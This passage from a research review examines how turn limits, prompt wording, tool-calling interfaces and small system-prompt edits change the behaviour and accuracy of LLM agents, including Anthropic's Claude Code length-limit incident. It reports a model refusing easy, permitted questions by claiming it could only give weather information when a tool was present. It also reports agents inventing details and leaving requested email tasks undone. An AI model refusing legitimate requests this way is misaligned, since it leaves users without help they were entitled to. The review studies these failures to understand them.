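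Grok 4.7's gain with the cap of 45 is harder to dismiss. It solved 25 tasks instead of 11, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 16 to 40 points. But it solved only 15 with no cap, and it could have done everything it did in the capped runs without a cap too, unless it knew about the cap and planned around it. The gain may well be real, but a single set of runs isn't enough to establish that 45 is the best cap.

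With the extra steps, the agents seem to have completed more of the required examinations without changing many diagnoses. On average across the five models, the share of tasks in which the agent used every required tool rose from 51% with the default cap to 64% with the cap of 45, and was 60% with no cap. Diagnostic accuracy was 80% with the default cap and 82% with no cap. The agents couldn't use the extra steps for a longer interview, because the limit of ten turns with the patient stayed in place.

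### What longer limits bought

Once an agent has ten or twenty turns, raising the limit has usually improved diagnostic accuracy by a few points at most, and sometimes not at all. The increase in token use is much clearer. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) compared psychiatric interviews of up to 16 and up to 24 exchanges on the same 53 simulated patients. An exchange is a question and the patient's reply. The interviewer can also call tools within an exchange, so exchanges aren't equivalent to KlinikeBench's steps.

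The experiment used two interviewers, both running on GPT-5.6 Terra. One had a plain prompt, and the other could also keep notes and look up diagnostic criteria. A separate agent then read the transcript and made the diagnosis, with either a plain prompt or a more detailed procedure and a reference tool.

| Interviewer | Diagnosing agent | Correct first diagnoses, 16 exchanges | 24 exchanges | Increase in tokens |
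|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 39 of 53 | 40 of 53 | 80% |
| Plain | With tool | 40 of 53 | 40 of 53 | 68% |
| With tools | Plain | 44 of 53 | 41 of 53 | 53% |
| With tools | With tool | 44 of 53 | 44 of 53 | 51% |

Using the better interviewer increased the number of correct diagnoses more than lengthening the interview did. At 16 exchanges, the better interviewer added four or five correct diagnoses, while the extra eight exchanges added one at most. But it also used far more tokens. Mohammadi and colleagues ran new interviews for the longer limit instead of continuing the old ones, so differences of a few cases could again be noise.

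The token count can grow faster than the number of exchanges because the model rereads the conversation each time. Suppose that the instructions take up $s$ tokens and each exchange adds $m$ more. Over $n$ exchanges, the model processes roughly

$$T(n) = ns + m\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. Going from 16 to 24 exchanges multiplies the first part by 1.5 and the second by about 2.2. The measured increases, from 51% to 80%, lie between these values. Vendors often charge less for text that the model has already processed, so the bill may grow more slowly than the token count.

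In *STAGE-Med*, Li, Pu and colleagues (2026) had three agents investigate each of 500 cases from real hospital records and then combined the agents' lists of likely diagnoses. Raising the limit from 6 to 24 steps per agent increased accuracy only from 35.5% to 38.0%, while the average number of tokens per case grew by a factor of 4.4, from 36,895 to 162,565. Some of the extra steps may have added little information, because agents received no result when they requested a test the hospital had never carried out.

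Li and colleagues got slightly better accuracy, 38.3%, by adding a fourth agent and keeping the limit at six steps. This took 49,193 tokens per case, less than a third as many as the longer runs. They reached 43.6% with 26,583 tokens per case by having three agents specialise in medical history, laboratory tests and imaging, while a fourth investigated independently without restrictions. Each agent had six steps.

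## The same questions under five wordings, with tools

In the heavy-atom example, Qwen3-8B skipped the counting tool under one of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's five wordings, and gave its only wrong answer there. The molecule is C=CC1=C(C=CC(=C1)Br)Br, in a notation that writes structures as text. It has eight carbon atoms and two bromine atoms, so the answer is ten. The unsuccessful wording puts the molecule before the question, but so does one of the four successful wordings, so the order can't be the whole explanation.

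Tools increased the effect of wording on many comparisons between models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had predicted, before seeing the results, that tools would halve this effect, because a counting tool returns the same number however the question is phrased.

### Models, questions and conditions

The experiments tested six open models (Qwen3-8B, Phi-4, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen3-30B-A3B) on 2,205 questions from five domains. For molecules and graphs (networks of points joined by lines), a tool can answer every question outright. The music tools read a score and were right on 99% of questions about the number of bars but only 63% of those about the key. For financial tables and mathematics, the tools return values, such as those in one row of a table, that the model still has to combine.

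The five wordings in each domain are versions of the same request. One molecule wording ends with "Reply with a single letter" and another with "Respond with only the option letter". None of the wordings mentions tools. A description before the wording lists the tools and gives the format for calling one, which is a line that starts with CALL. The model can make up to six calls.

The same questions and wordings ran under several conditions. The table shows the accuracy of two models on the molecule questions.

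| Condition | What the model can use | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | The question alone | 43% | 52% |
| Reasoning | Its own written reasoning before it answers | 52% | 57% |
| Tool loop | Up to six tool calls | 92% | 75% |
| Empty tools | The same loop, but every tool returns "no information" | 44% | 51% |
| Supplied result | The tool's result, already in the prompt | 99% | 98% |

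Tools that returned empty results barely helped, so the gains came from the results and not from the loop. Phi-4 was almost always right when it had the tool result, but it scored only 75% in the tool loop because it called a tool in half of its runs.

Three models also had a native interface, in which the model makes tool calls in its own structured format instead of writing them as lines of text.

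### Wording spread and reversed rankings

To measure how much a comparison depends on wording, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski take the difference in accuracy between models $a$ and $b$ under each wording $w$,

$$D_{ab}(w) = \text{acc}_a(w) - \text{acc}_b(w),$$

and define the wording spread of the pair as the range of this difference:

$$S_{ab} = \max_w D_{ab}(w) - \min_w D_{ab}(w).$$

Suppose model A scores 0.95 under one wording and 0.74 under another, while model B scores 0.85 under both. A leads B by 0.10 under the first wording and trails by 0.11 under the second, so the spread in A's lead is 0.21. If the change in wording shifted both models' scores by the same amount, the spread would be zero.

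Six models make 15 pairs, and the researchers wrote each molecule in four notations, giving 60 comparisons. The median spread was 0.17 with the tool loop and 0.02 with the supplied result, and the loop had the larger spread in 54 of the 60. Compared with reasoning without tools, the loop had a larger spread in 37 comparisons and a smaller one in two. The effect was weaker in the other domains, where the median increase over reasoning without tools was between 0.03 and 0.08.

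Some rankings also reversed. A pair of models counted as reversed only if one led the other by more than 5 percentage points under one wording and trailed it by more than 5 under another. With the tool loop, four of the 15 pairs reversed in molecules, four in music and two in mathematics. No pair reversed without tools, whether or not the models reasoned first.

This matters more for someone publishing a ranking than for a developer choosing a model. Picking the best model under one wording and then using it with the others lowered accuracy by an average of 3 points in music and less than 1 point elsewhere.

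Part of the study supports Hua and colleagues' objection about scoring. On graph questions without tools, the median spread was 0.25 when the researchers took the most probable first letter as the answer, and 0.05 when they read the letter after an answer line. But they also used an answer line in the tool loop, where some spread remained, and unreadable answers did not account for it.

### Accuracy depends on how often the model calls

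A model's accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy in runs with a tool call and in runs without one:

$$\text{acc}(w) = a_w^0 + c_w\,(a_w^1 - a_w^0).$$

Here $c_w$ is the call frequency under wording $w$, $a_w^1$ is the accuracy of runs with at least one call, and $a_w^0$ is the accuracy of runs with no calls. The equation always holds because it only adds up these two groups of runs.

Suppose a model is right in 98% of runs when it calls the tool and 45% when it doesn't. If it calls the tool in 95% of runs, its accuracy is $0.45 + 0.95 \times 0.53 \approx 0.95$. If another wording lowers the call frequency to 55%, its accuracy falls to $0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.53 \approx 0.74$. Accuracy falls because the model gets the tool's results less often, although it uses them as well as before.

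The results for real molecules are similar. Under every wording, the models were right in 97% to 100% of the runs where they called a tool, so each model's accuracy rose and fell with how often it called one.

Usually the accuracies with and without a call change somewhat too. To separate the two kinds of change, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compare each wording with a reference, marked with a star, that pools the runs under all five wordings. The part of the change in accuracy that goes with call frequency is

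$$C_w = \tfrac{1}{2}(c_w - c_*)\left[(a_w^1 - a_w^0) + (a_*^1 - a_*^0)\right].$$

This multiplies the change in call frequency by the average of the old and new accuracy gaps between runs with and without a call. The rest of the change in accuracy is the conditional-accuracy component.

Suppose the invented model's accuracy without a call also falls from 0.45 to 0.40 under the second wording, and the first wording is the reference. Total accuracy then falls by about 0.23. The call-frequency component is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times (-0.40) \times (0.58 + 0.53) \approx -0.22$, so the other component accounts for only about 0.01 of the fall.

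For pairs of models, the researchers calculated the share of the variation in $D_{ab}$ across wordings that was associated with the call-frequency components. It was 94% in molecules, 75% in graphs and 57% in music, but only 6% in tables and 7% in mathematics.

### Why the split is not causal

These shares don't show what would happen if a model called the tool more often, because the runs with and without a call involve different questions. A model might skip the tool mainly on small molecules, which it can count unaided. Its accuracy without a call would then be high, and the difference in accuracy would understate how much the tool helps with larger molecules.

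The overall call frequency can also hide changes on individual questions. On graphs, Mistral-Small-24B's call frequency varied by only 6 points across wordings, but in 38% of cases it called a tool for the same question under some wordings and not others.

Accuracy in runs without a tool call also isn't the same as accuracy when no tool is available. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions, with and without access to a related tool that couldn't answer them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4% when the tool was available, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of runs. For example, it correctly identified an anemometer, which measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information.

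Paturi and colleagues then added four sentences to the system prompt, explaining that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer. Flash-Lite's accuracy on these questions rose to 64.4%. On questions that did need the tool, the same sentences raised Flash-Lite's call frequency from 85.8% to 90.0% but lowered GPT-OSS 20B's from 94.4% to 72.4%.

### Which changes made calling more consistent

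Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also changed the loop directly, which gives better evidence about causes than the split does. For molecules, the table shows the range of each model's call frequency across the five wordings. The last column gives the number of comparisons between models in which the spread was larger with tools than without.

| Change to the loop | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | Larger spread than without tools |
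|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 points | 27 | 22 | 10 of 12 |
| Four times the token budget | 41 | 25 | not run | 4 of 4 |
| Half of the tool results wrong | 42 | 25 | 23 | 0 of 12 |
| "Answer only" clause removed | 35 | 21 | 8 | 7 of 12 |
| One refusal of an answer without a call | 1 | 14 | 21 | 1 of 12 |
| Second tool description | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 of 12 |
| Third tool description | 34 | 30 | 11 | 9 of 12 |
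| Native interface | 0 | not run | 0 | 0 of 12 |

The native interface run used Mistral-Small-24B instead of Phi-4. With the text loop, the group that included Mistral-Small-24B also had a larger spread in 10 of 12 comparisons. The native interface made all three models call a tool in every molecule run, and the second description had nearly the same effect on its group. The third description didn't, so changing how the tools are described does not fix the problem by itself.

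When the program refused an answer without a call once, Qwen3-8B almost always called the tool afterwards. Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B often just answered again.

A larger token budget hardly changed how often the models called tools. The share of runs that hit the budget fell from 12% to 1% for Qwen3-8B and from 22% to 2% for Phi-4, but call frequencies varied as much as before. Running out of tokens therefore did not cause most of the missed calls, although it did happen in the heavy-atom example.

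Wrong tool results removed the extra spread in accuracy, though the models called the tool just as often. The spread disappeared only because the tool had become less useful. If half of the results are wrong, a run with a call is not much more accurate than one without, so by the identity, changes in call frequency hardly affect accuracy.

### The "answer only" clause

The wordings end with different instructions about answer format, which the researchers replaced with one shared sentence. This helped Llama-3.1-8B a lot, especially on graphs, where its range fell from 69 points to 9. It made much less difference to Qwen3-8B and Phi-4.

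The effect was largest for Qwen2.5-72B, an older model that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested separately. It called a tool in at most 3% of runs with the wording "Respond with only the option letter" and in at least 61% with each of the other wordings. Without the format clauses, it called a tool in every run.

A model that follows this clause literally has good reason not to call a tool. In the text loop, a tool call is a line of the response, and the clause permits only a letter. The conflict is weaker in the native interface, where a call is separate from the answer. But the small difference in phrasing also mattered, because the model called tools far more often under "Reply with a single letter", which should cause the same conflict.

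The position of the tool description mattered too. With the description in the system prompt, Qwen3-8B called a tool in every molecule run, whatever the wording, but Llama-3.1-8B's range increased from 22 points to 52. The six models barely agreed on which wordings led to more calls, so no wording was bad for every model.

### When a tool result is only part of the answer

On table and mathematics questions, most models were less accurate with tools than with reasoning alone. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on table questions fell from 55% to 22%. Wording affected comparisons here too, but how often models called tools explained little of the variation. The cause could be which tool a model chose, what it entered or how it used the result.

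Some of the spread came from the tool-calling loop itself. The spread was larger with empty tools than with reasoning in 32 of 45 table comparisons, but working tools increased it in only 15. Four models kept calling the empty tools until they reached the six-call limit in 17% to 68% of table runs. An agent that doesn't stop after repeated useless results can waste its whole turn budget, so more calls don't always mean a more careful investigation.

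The native interface did not always keep call frequency consistent across wordings either. With it, Mistral-Small-24B's call frequency ranged from 28% to 90% on table questions, and Qwen3-8B's ranged from 24% to 84% on mathematics questions. With the text loop, Qwen3-8B's range in mathematics was only 9 points.

### How the calling format affects the decision to call

A model's decision to call a tool can depend on a single word. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, gave Qwen3-8B pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb. The model began a tool call when the verb was "write" but replied in text when it was "discuss". These wordings aren't equivalent, because a discussion may not need a tool, but the pairs let the researchers locate the decision inside the model.

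They recorded the model's internal activity just before it began its reply and averaged the difference between "write" and "discuss" requests. Adding this difference to the activity for "discuss" requests made the model call the tool every time, and subtracting it from the activity for "write" requests stopped the calls. In long simulated telecom support conversations with many tools, subtracting it prevented 37% of the calls, and adding it produced calls in 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text.

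Gong and colleagues also removed parts of the surrounding prompt. When they left only the template that shows how to write a call, the model nearly always called a tool, whatever the request. When the prompt also contained the tool definitions, whether the model called a tool depended much more on the wording. This might help explain why the interface and the tool description had such large effects in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's study, but Gong and colleagues did not test equivalent wordings.

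A program can also prevent tool calls. Developers often force a model to answer in JSON, a structured text format that other software can read. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) found that this cut the tool-call rate of every open model tested from 100% to 0%, while GPT-5.4-mini stayed at 100%. Instructions that required a tool call made no difference.

In the Qwen models, a tool call starts with the character "<". The program blocked that character because valid JSON can't begin with it. The test had only five rounds per condition, but the blocked character clearly explains the missing calls. The researchers restored them by letting the model use its tools first and enforcing the JSON format only for the final answer.

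The effect of the interface also varies among commercial models. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared tool calls written in JSON with calls written as part of a short program. The three GPT-5.6 models were 4.2 to 10.6 points more accurate when they wrote programs, whereas GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini were 19.7 to 26.9 points less accurate. Changing the interface therefore shifted the gap between any of the newer models and any of the older ones by at least 23.9 points.

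Models sometimes call tools more accurately in plain language than in a structured format. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) found that switching to plain language raised the average accuracy of calls from 69.1% to 87.5%. It measured whether the calls were correct, while Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results for the native interface concern how consistently models call tools under different wordings.

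### How far the five-wordings results reach

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested only open models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models were not always more consistent. Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters or more called tools under almost every wording, but the older 72-billion-parameter model varied the most across wordings. Qwen3-8B called a tool in 12% of molecule runs with its thinking mode on and 84% with it off, so the results may not apply to current models that reason by default.

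Each domain had only five wordings, all in English. When the researchers added five more for three models, the molecule spreads with tools grew by a median factor of 2.88, so 0.17 is not an upper limit. The researchers can conclude little about new wordings, because only 6 of the 37 molecule comparisons that had widened relative to reasoning remained clearly wider when they allowed for the choice of wordings as well as questions.

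The tasks also exaggerate the importance of a tool call, because one call is usually enough to answer a question about molecules or graphs, whereas most agents have to combine several results. The study scored only answers, not justifications.

Wording can also affect how models use a tool's result. *MemToC* (2026) tests what models do when a tool's result contradicts what they remember. Across three wordings of the questions, the share of wrong results that a model followed varied by 11 to 18 points. The prompt also included a sentence saying that models could not call the tool again. Without that sentence, Llama-3.1-8B followed correct results 9.3 points less often.

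### Email agents that leave work undone

Chen, Dutt and colleagues found in *Lost in the Request* (2026) that a more recent commercial model, GPT-5.6 Terra, also did less work when the wording changed. They varied the user's request, not the system prompt. One language model rewrote each request in different styles, and another checked that each rewrite still asked for the same thing. An indirect version hints at the request or states a need, while a formal version uses complete sentences without slang or contractions.

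Chen and colleagues tested the agent on 90 email tasks from WorkBench, a set of office tasks. Its success rate was 90.7% with the original requests, and fell by 12.2 percentage points with formal requests and 10.7 with indirect ones. These similar losses arose in different ways. The share of tasks in which the agent made no tool call rose from 0.4% to 12.2% with formal requests, but only to 1.5% with indirect ones.

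If tasks without a tool call always fail and the others succeed as often as before, the call-frequency identity implies that the extra missed calls would lower accuracy by about 11 points for formal requests and 1 point for indirect ones. Missed calls can therefore explain most of the loss with formal requests. With indirect requests, the agent usually called tools but made the wrong calls or too few.

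The pattern was similar on ToolTalk, a set of 50 longer conversations. Formal requests reduced success by 13.9 points and indirect ones by 22.4. The agent left out more required calls but did not take significantly more wrong actions.

Chen and colleagues treat all of this as unreliability, which is fairer for formal requests than for indirect ones. A hint can leave it unclear whether the user wants the agent to act, in a way that a polite, complete sentence does not, so an agent that holds back may be reading the hint reasonably. For example, Anthropic warns developers that Claude may respond to "can you suggest some changes" with suggestions instead of edits.

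Rewriting itself could also cause some of the loss. Shorter versions, which the researchers intended as a neutral control, lowered success on ToolTalk by 9.0 points.

The ToolTalk results also suggest that the models' ranking reverses with the wording. Adding the reported changes to the baseline scores puts GPT-5.4-mini about 6 points ahead of Kimi K2.6 when requests contain extra chatter and about 15 points behind when they are formal. The wording spread is therefore at least 21 points, though this figure is rough because it is based on only 50 conversations.

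### Frontier models and a contrary result

There is little comparable evidence for the strongest models. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to describe a creature from another planet and scored how much it differed from life on Earth. With the original prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.26 and GPT-6 Astra scored 3.07. When the prompt asked for a being that "evolved" on the planet, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.50 and GPT-6 Astra scored 5.07. Each model wrote only ten responses per rewording, and "evolved" may have changed the task slightly. The models also had no tools, so the test can't show whether wording affects how often they use them.

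*Read and Ignore* (2026) found much more stable behavior in agents that could choose what to do. In a pilot of 80 runs, two models received reworded versions of open-ended prompts. The main patterns, including whether an agent produced something and whether it used its full turn budget, stayed the same under every rewording. These patterns are broad, so an agent could call different tools or reach different conclusions without changing them. Still, the result suggests that an agent that tends to use every available turn may do so however the developer phrases the prompt.

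## Small edits to the system prompt in coding and tool-calling agents

Developers often add a line to a system prompt to fix one annoyance, without meaning to change the quality of the agent's work. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to make its coding agent, Claude Code, less wordy. The company removed the line four days later because the agent's code had got worse.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, says that Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot, which made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. The new line told the agent to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 words in final responses unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no regression, and Anthropic released the line with the model on 16 April.

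### Two earlier faults

Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March, so the length limits can't explain most of their complaints. Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
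| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for earlier edits remain available on later turns. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, the program was supposed to delete old reasoning once, but it did so on every later turn of the session. The agent became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

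The lower effort setting and the bug overlapped for almost two weeks. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and the effort change affected only people who used the default, so a user could encounter both, one or neither. Together, the complaints looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first found hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its own tests didn't reproduce the problems, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions.

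The length limits came after both faults had ended, but on the same day as Opus 4.7, a new model with a higher default effort setting. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* describes Opus 4.7 as calling tools less often and reasoning more than Opus 4.6, so a user who noticed fewer tool calls after 16 April couldn't know whether the model or the prompt was responsible. Users who stayed with Opus 4.6 would have given a cleaner comparison, because their prompt changed but their model didn't.

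### Removing one line at a time

During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to find out what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. An experiment that removes one component like this is called an ablation. If $m(P)$ is the agent's score with the full prompt $P$, the effect of line $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = m(P) - m(P_{-i}),$$

where $P_{-i}$ is the prompt without that line. A negative value means that the line lowers the score. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic took the length limits out.

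Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give its error margin or specify whether 3% means percentage points. A drop this small is hard to measure. Suppose an agent solves 70% of tasks, and the evaluator runs each prompt once on its own sample of $N$ tasks. For a drop of 3 points to be twice its standard error, the evaluator needs

$$N \approx \frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.015^2} \approx 1{,}870$$

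tasks per prompt. Fewer would do if both prompts ran on the same tasks, or if the evaluator repeated the runs. Chance is also more likely to produce a drop somewhere when a developer runs many evaluations. On the other hand, the drop appeared in two models, which makes an accident less likely. Removing the line was a sensible decision even on this evidence, since the agent could do its job without it.

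Testing one line at a time can also miss effects that depend on other lines. If two lines both ask for short answers, removing either may change nothing because the other still applies. Anthropic's report says the length limits did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same line might be harmless in a different prompt. A factorial design, which tests combinations of lines, can detect these effects.

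Removing text also shortens the prompt, which can itself affect the results. *VibeMemBench* (2026) controlled for this when testing whether stray instructions in old transcripts harmed coding agents that received the transcripts as memory. Removing the suspect lines raised the number of successful runs by 0.60 per group of four, but removing the same number of other lines raised it by 0.48. The instructions may therefore have done little harm beyond making the transcript longer. Length matters much less for a line as short as Anthropic's.

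Anthropic also reports no turn counts or measure of explanation quality. The agents may have investigated less, or just as much but made worse decisions. The 100-word limit could also have led them to leave out reasons without changing their code, which an evaluation that only tests the code would not detect.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo that comes closer to measuring behaviour. She analysed 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. InfoQ relates this shift to all three changes together, so the audit can't isolate the effect of the length limits. InfoQ also reports a user's claim that brevity instructions remained in the prompt after 20 April. It treats the success of that user's workaround as confirming Anthropic's diagnosis,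 but one user's impression is weak support for that.

### Does a limit on text also limit reasoning?

The drop may occur because the agent uses the text between tool calls to work things out. For example, if it writes that a test fails because the program reads a date twice, that sentence stays in the conversation and can guide the next few turns. An agent limited to 25 words might leave it out and later search for the cause again. Anthropic did not test this explanation.

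A request for brevity could affect both a Claude model's reasoning and the text it shows the user, even though the two can be separate and the line mentioned only text. In *SEER* (2025), a system prompt asking for concise reasoning shortened the reasoning of most models, in one case by more than half, and accuracy often held steady. But that prompt asked for shorter reasoning directly, so the result doesn't show that a limit on visible text has the same effect.

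The model also doesn't always reason separately. Before the length limits were introduced, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on Hacker News, examined five transcripts from a user who had complained. On the turns where Claude had invented details, such as a version number, it had produced no separate reasoning. On such turns, the model can reason only in its visible text. These are only a few cases, and harder turns may differ from easier ones in other ways.

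Experiments on reasoning before a tool call don't support a simple version of the hypothesis. In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) gave small models a request and two to four functions, and limited how many tokens they could write before choosing a function. Twenty-five English words are roughly 33 tokens, close to one of the study's limits, 32 tokens.

| Reasoning allowed before the call | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
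|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 40.5% |
| 32 tokens | 64.0% | 82.5% |
| 256 tokens | 25.0% | 18.0% |

With 32 tokens of reasoning, the smaller model chose the wrong available function in 1.5% of tasks, compared with 30.5% when it couldn't reason first. With 256 tokens, its reasoning often led it to choose the wrong function or invent one. A 25-word limit would have helped in these tasks. But they needed only one decision, whereas fixing software can take dozens that depend on each other.

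Asking for more text can prevent tool calls. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, prompting Llama-3.1-8B to reason first lowered its accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because the model described the tool call without making it.

Keeping earlier reasoning seems more valuable on longer tasks, although the evidence is mixed. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that keeping reasoning from previous turns improved results, especially in software engineering and deep search. *DeepTool* (2026) found an improvement on all seven of its benchmarks. However, in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all previous reasoning did not lower the average score on 80 office, coding, security and web tasks, though it did change how many calls the agents made. All three experiments resemble Claude Code's deletion bug more than its length limits, because the agent still wrote its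 reasoning before the program removed it.

It is also unclear how closely Claude kept to the limits. *OctoBench* (2026) gave agents a 300-word limit in the system prompt while the user asked for as much detail as possible. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed within the limit in 50% of cases, and MiniMax-M2 never did. The hypothesis remains plausible for long coding tasks, but nobody has tested it with the line Anthropic used.

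### One-sentence additions with the tool calls counted

In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) provide the kind of counts that Anthropic's report lacks. They added single instructions to the user's request, not the system prompt, and ran seven models on 24 small coding tasks. One instruction was to be absolutely confident and to re-verify the change repeatedly. In the six open models, this increased reasoning by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9 and added a median of 1.75 tool calls after the tests had already passed, but the success rate did not improve.

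Asking agents to develop and compare several approaches increased their reasoning by a factor of 2.4 to 7.4 but hardly changed the number of tool calls. They succeeded in 95.2% of runs with this request and 96.5% without it. Restating the whole task in more words had almost no effect on cost, so the extra reasoning came from what the instructions asked for, not their length.

The agents already solved nearly all of these tasks, so extra work could not help much. Harm from an instruction to do less could also go unnoticed on tasks this easy. One addition told the agent to make the smallest sufficient change and stop as soon as it met the acceptance criteria. This did no damage on clearly specified tasks. But on a task with an ambiguous specification, agents succeeded in all five runs without the instruction and failed in three of five with it, because they hadn't read a file that listed the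 requirements.

With so few runs, this could be luck. If three of the ten runs would have failed under any instruction, all three would fall in a given group of five by chance about one time in twelve. But the result shows how an instruction to save effort could pass weeks of tests and still cause trouble for users. If most of the test tasks specify exactly what to do, an agent that looks around less will usually still succeed.

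The surrounding program affected the number of turns even more than the wording did. With the same models, tasks and prompts, agents took two to seven times as many turns in Claude Code as in PI.DEV, a simpler program, and had similar success rates. A developer who tests a prompt edit in one program therefore can't assume it will have the same effect in another.

### Later changes to Claude Code's prompt

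After the incident, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the line-by-line ablations. Changes intended for one model would apply only to that model. Any edit that might make the agent less capable would also get a longer trial and a gradual release.

Three months later, Anthropic cut over 80% of the system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations, according to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) by Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar. The old prompt told the agent to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. The new one tells it to match the style of the surrounding code, including how many comments that code has.

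In an interview that Willison (2026) published as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Shihipar and his colleague Cat Wu said that older models still receive the full prompt because they need more explicit rules. Wu gave an example of an instruction that was usually but not always right. The prompt used to tell the agent to verify every change to a user interface, even when the user only wanted a quick text correction. An instruction like that adds turns to tasks that don't need them.

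Some of the lines deleted in the 80% cut may have helped and others hurt, leaving the total about the same, so the result doesn't show that every deleted line was useless. Anthropic also had a similar "no measurable loss" result before it released the length limits, although its evaluations are now broader. When asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt edit improved the product, Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence". The team was adding tests for behaviour that ordinary coding evaluations miss, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue.

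### A few added lines on a tool-calling benchmark

Adding instructions can also raise scores a great deal, as Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*. They used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right inputs. In its multi-turn tasks, a turn begins with a user's message and can include several rounds of calls, and so several passes through the agent's loop.

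The default prompt tells the model to return only function calls and to continue until it has fulfilled the request. Liu and colleagues wrote a stronger prompt with four added notes:

- Once a call has completed the request, summarise the result and stop. If no tool is suitable, say so, and if information is missing, ask for it.
- Before each call, check the tool's description and the inputs it requires.
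- Break complex requests into steps, return only the first step, and never make up inputs.
- After an error, use the tool's feedback to work out what went wrong, then try again until the task is finished or clearly impossible.

The table shows the scores of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged over three runs with different random seeds. The last row is for the model after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct tool calls.

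| Version | Multi-turn score | Single-turn score |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 22.7 ± 0.9 | 83.9 ± 0.5 |
| Stronger prompt | 37.2 ± 1.4 | 84.8 ± 0.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 39.4 ± 0.7 | 84.8 ± 0.9 |

The stronger prompt raised the multi-turn score by 14.5 points. When Liu and colleagues ran five models with ten seeds each, scores varied by up to about 3 points, so chance can't explain the gain. But a single run of this benchmark could easily miss a change as small as the 3% drop in Claude Code.

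Liu and colleagues describe the gain from the stronger prompt as comparable to, or larger than, what researchers typically attribute to reinforcement learning. In their own experiment, it was slightly smaller. The trained model scored 16.7 points more than the untrained model with the default prompt, and 2.2 points more than the untrained model with the stronger prompt. If a researcher gave the trained model a better prompt than the untrained one, most of the apparent benefit of training could come from the prompt.

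To check whether length alone mattered, Liu and colleagues repeated the default prompt until it was about as long as the stronger one. In single runs, the score was 22.9 with the default prompt, 23.6 with the repeated version, 36.0 with only the first two notes and 37.5 with all four. Length therefore contributed little, and the 1.5-point gain from the last two notes could be due to chance.

However, the stronger prompt does more than add notes to the default. It drops the ban on any text besides function calls, which was stricter than Anthropic's 25-word limit. It also asks for calls in JSON between tags instead of a bracketed list, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results show how much the calling format can matter. Testing a prompt with the new format but without the ban or the notes would show how much of the gain came from the notes. Counting the calls would show whether the instruction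 to stop after completing a request shortened the runs.

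## Agents that are told how many turns they have

The agent in the Marle Bridge example had six turns but didn't know it. The developer could have stated the limit in the prompt or had the program report after each turn how many were left. The developer could also have asked the agent to use few turns without giving a number.

| What the developer does | What the agent can plan for | What happens at the limit |
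|---|---|---|
| Hides the limit | Nothing, because it doesn't know when it will have to stop | The program ends the run without an answer or suddenly demands one |
| States the limit once | The whole run, if it keeps count of its turns | An agent that has kept count can have its answer ready |
| Adds a running countdown | Each step, in light of the turns left | The agent knows which turn is its last and can use it to answer |
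| Only advises the agent to be sparing | Doing less, without knowing how much less | There is nothing to reach, unless the developer has also set a hidden limit |

Researchers have mostly tested these options in separate studies, with different models and tasks, so any ranking of them is tentative.

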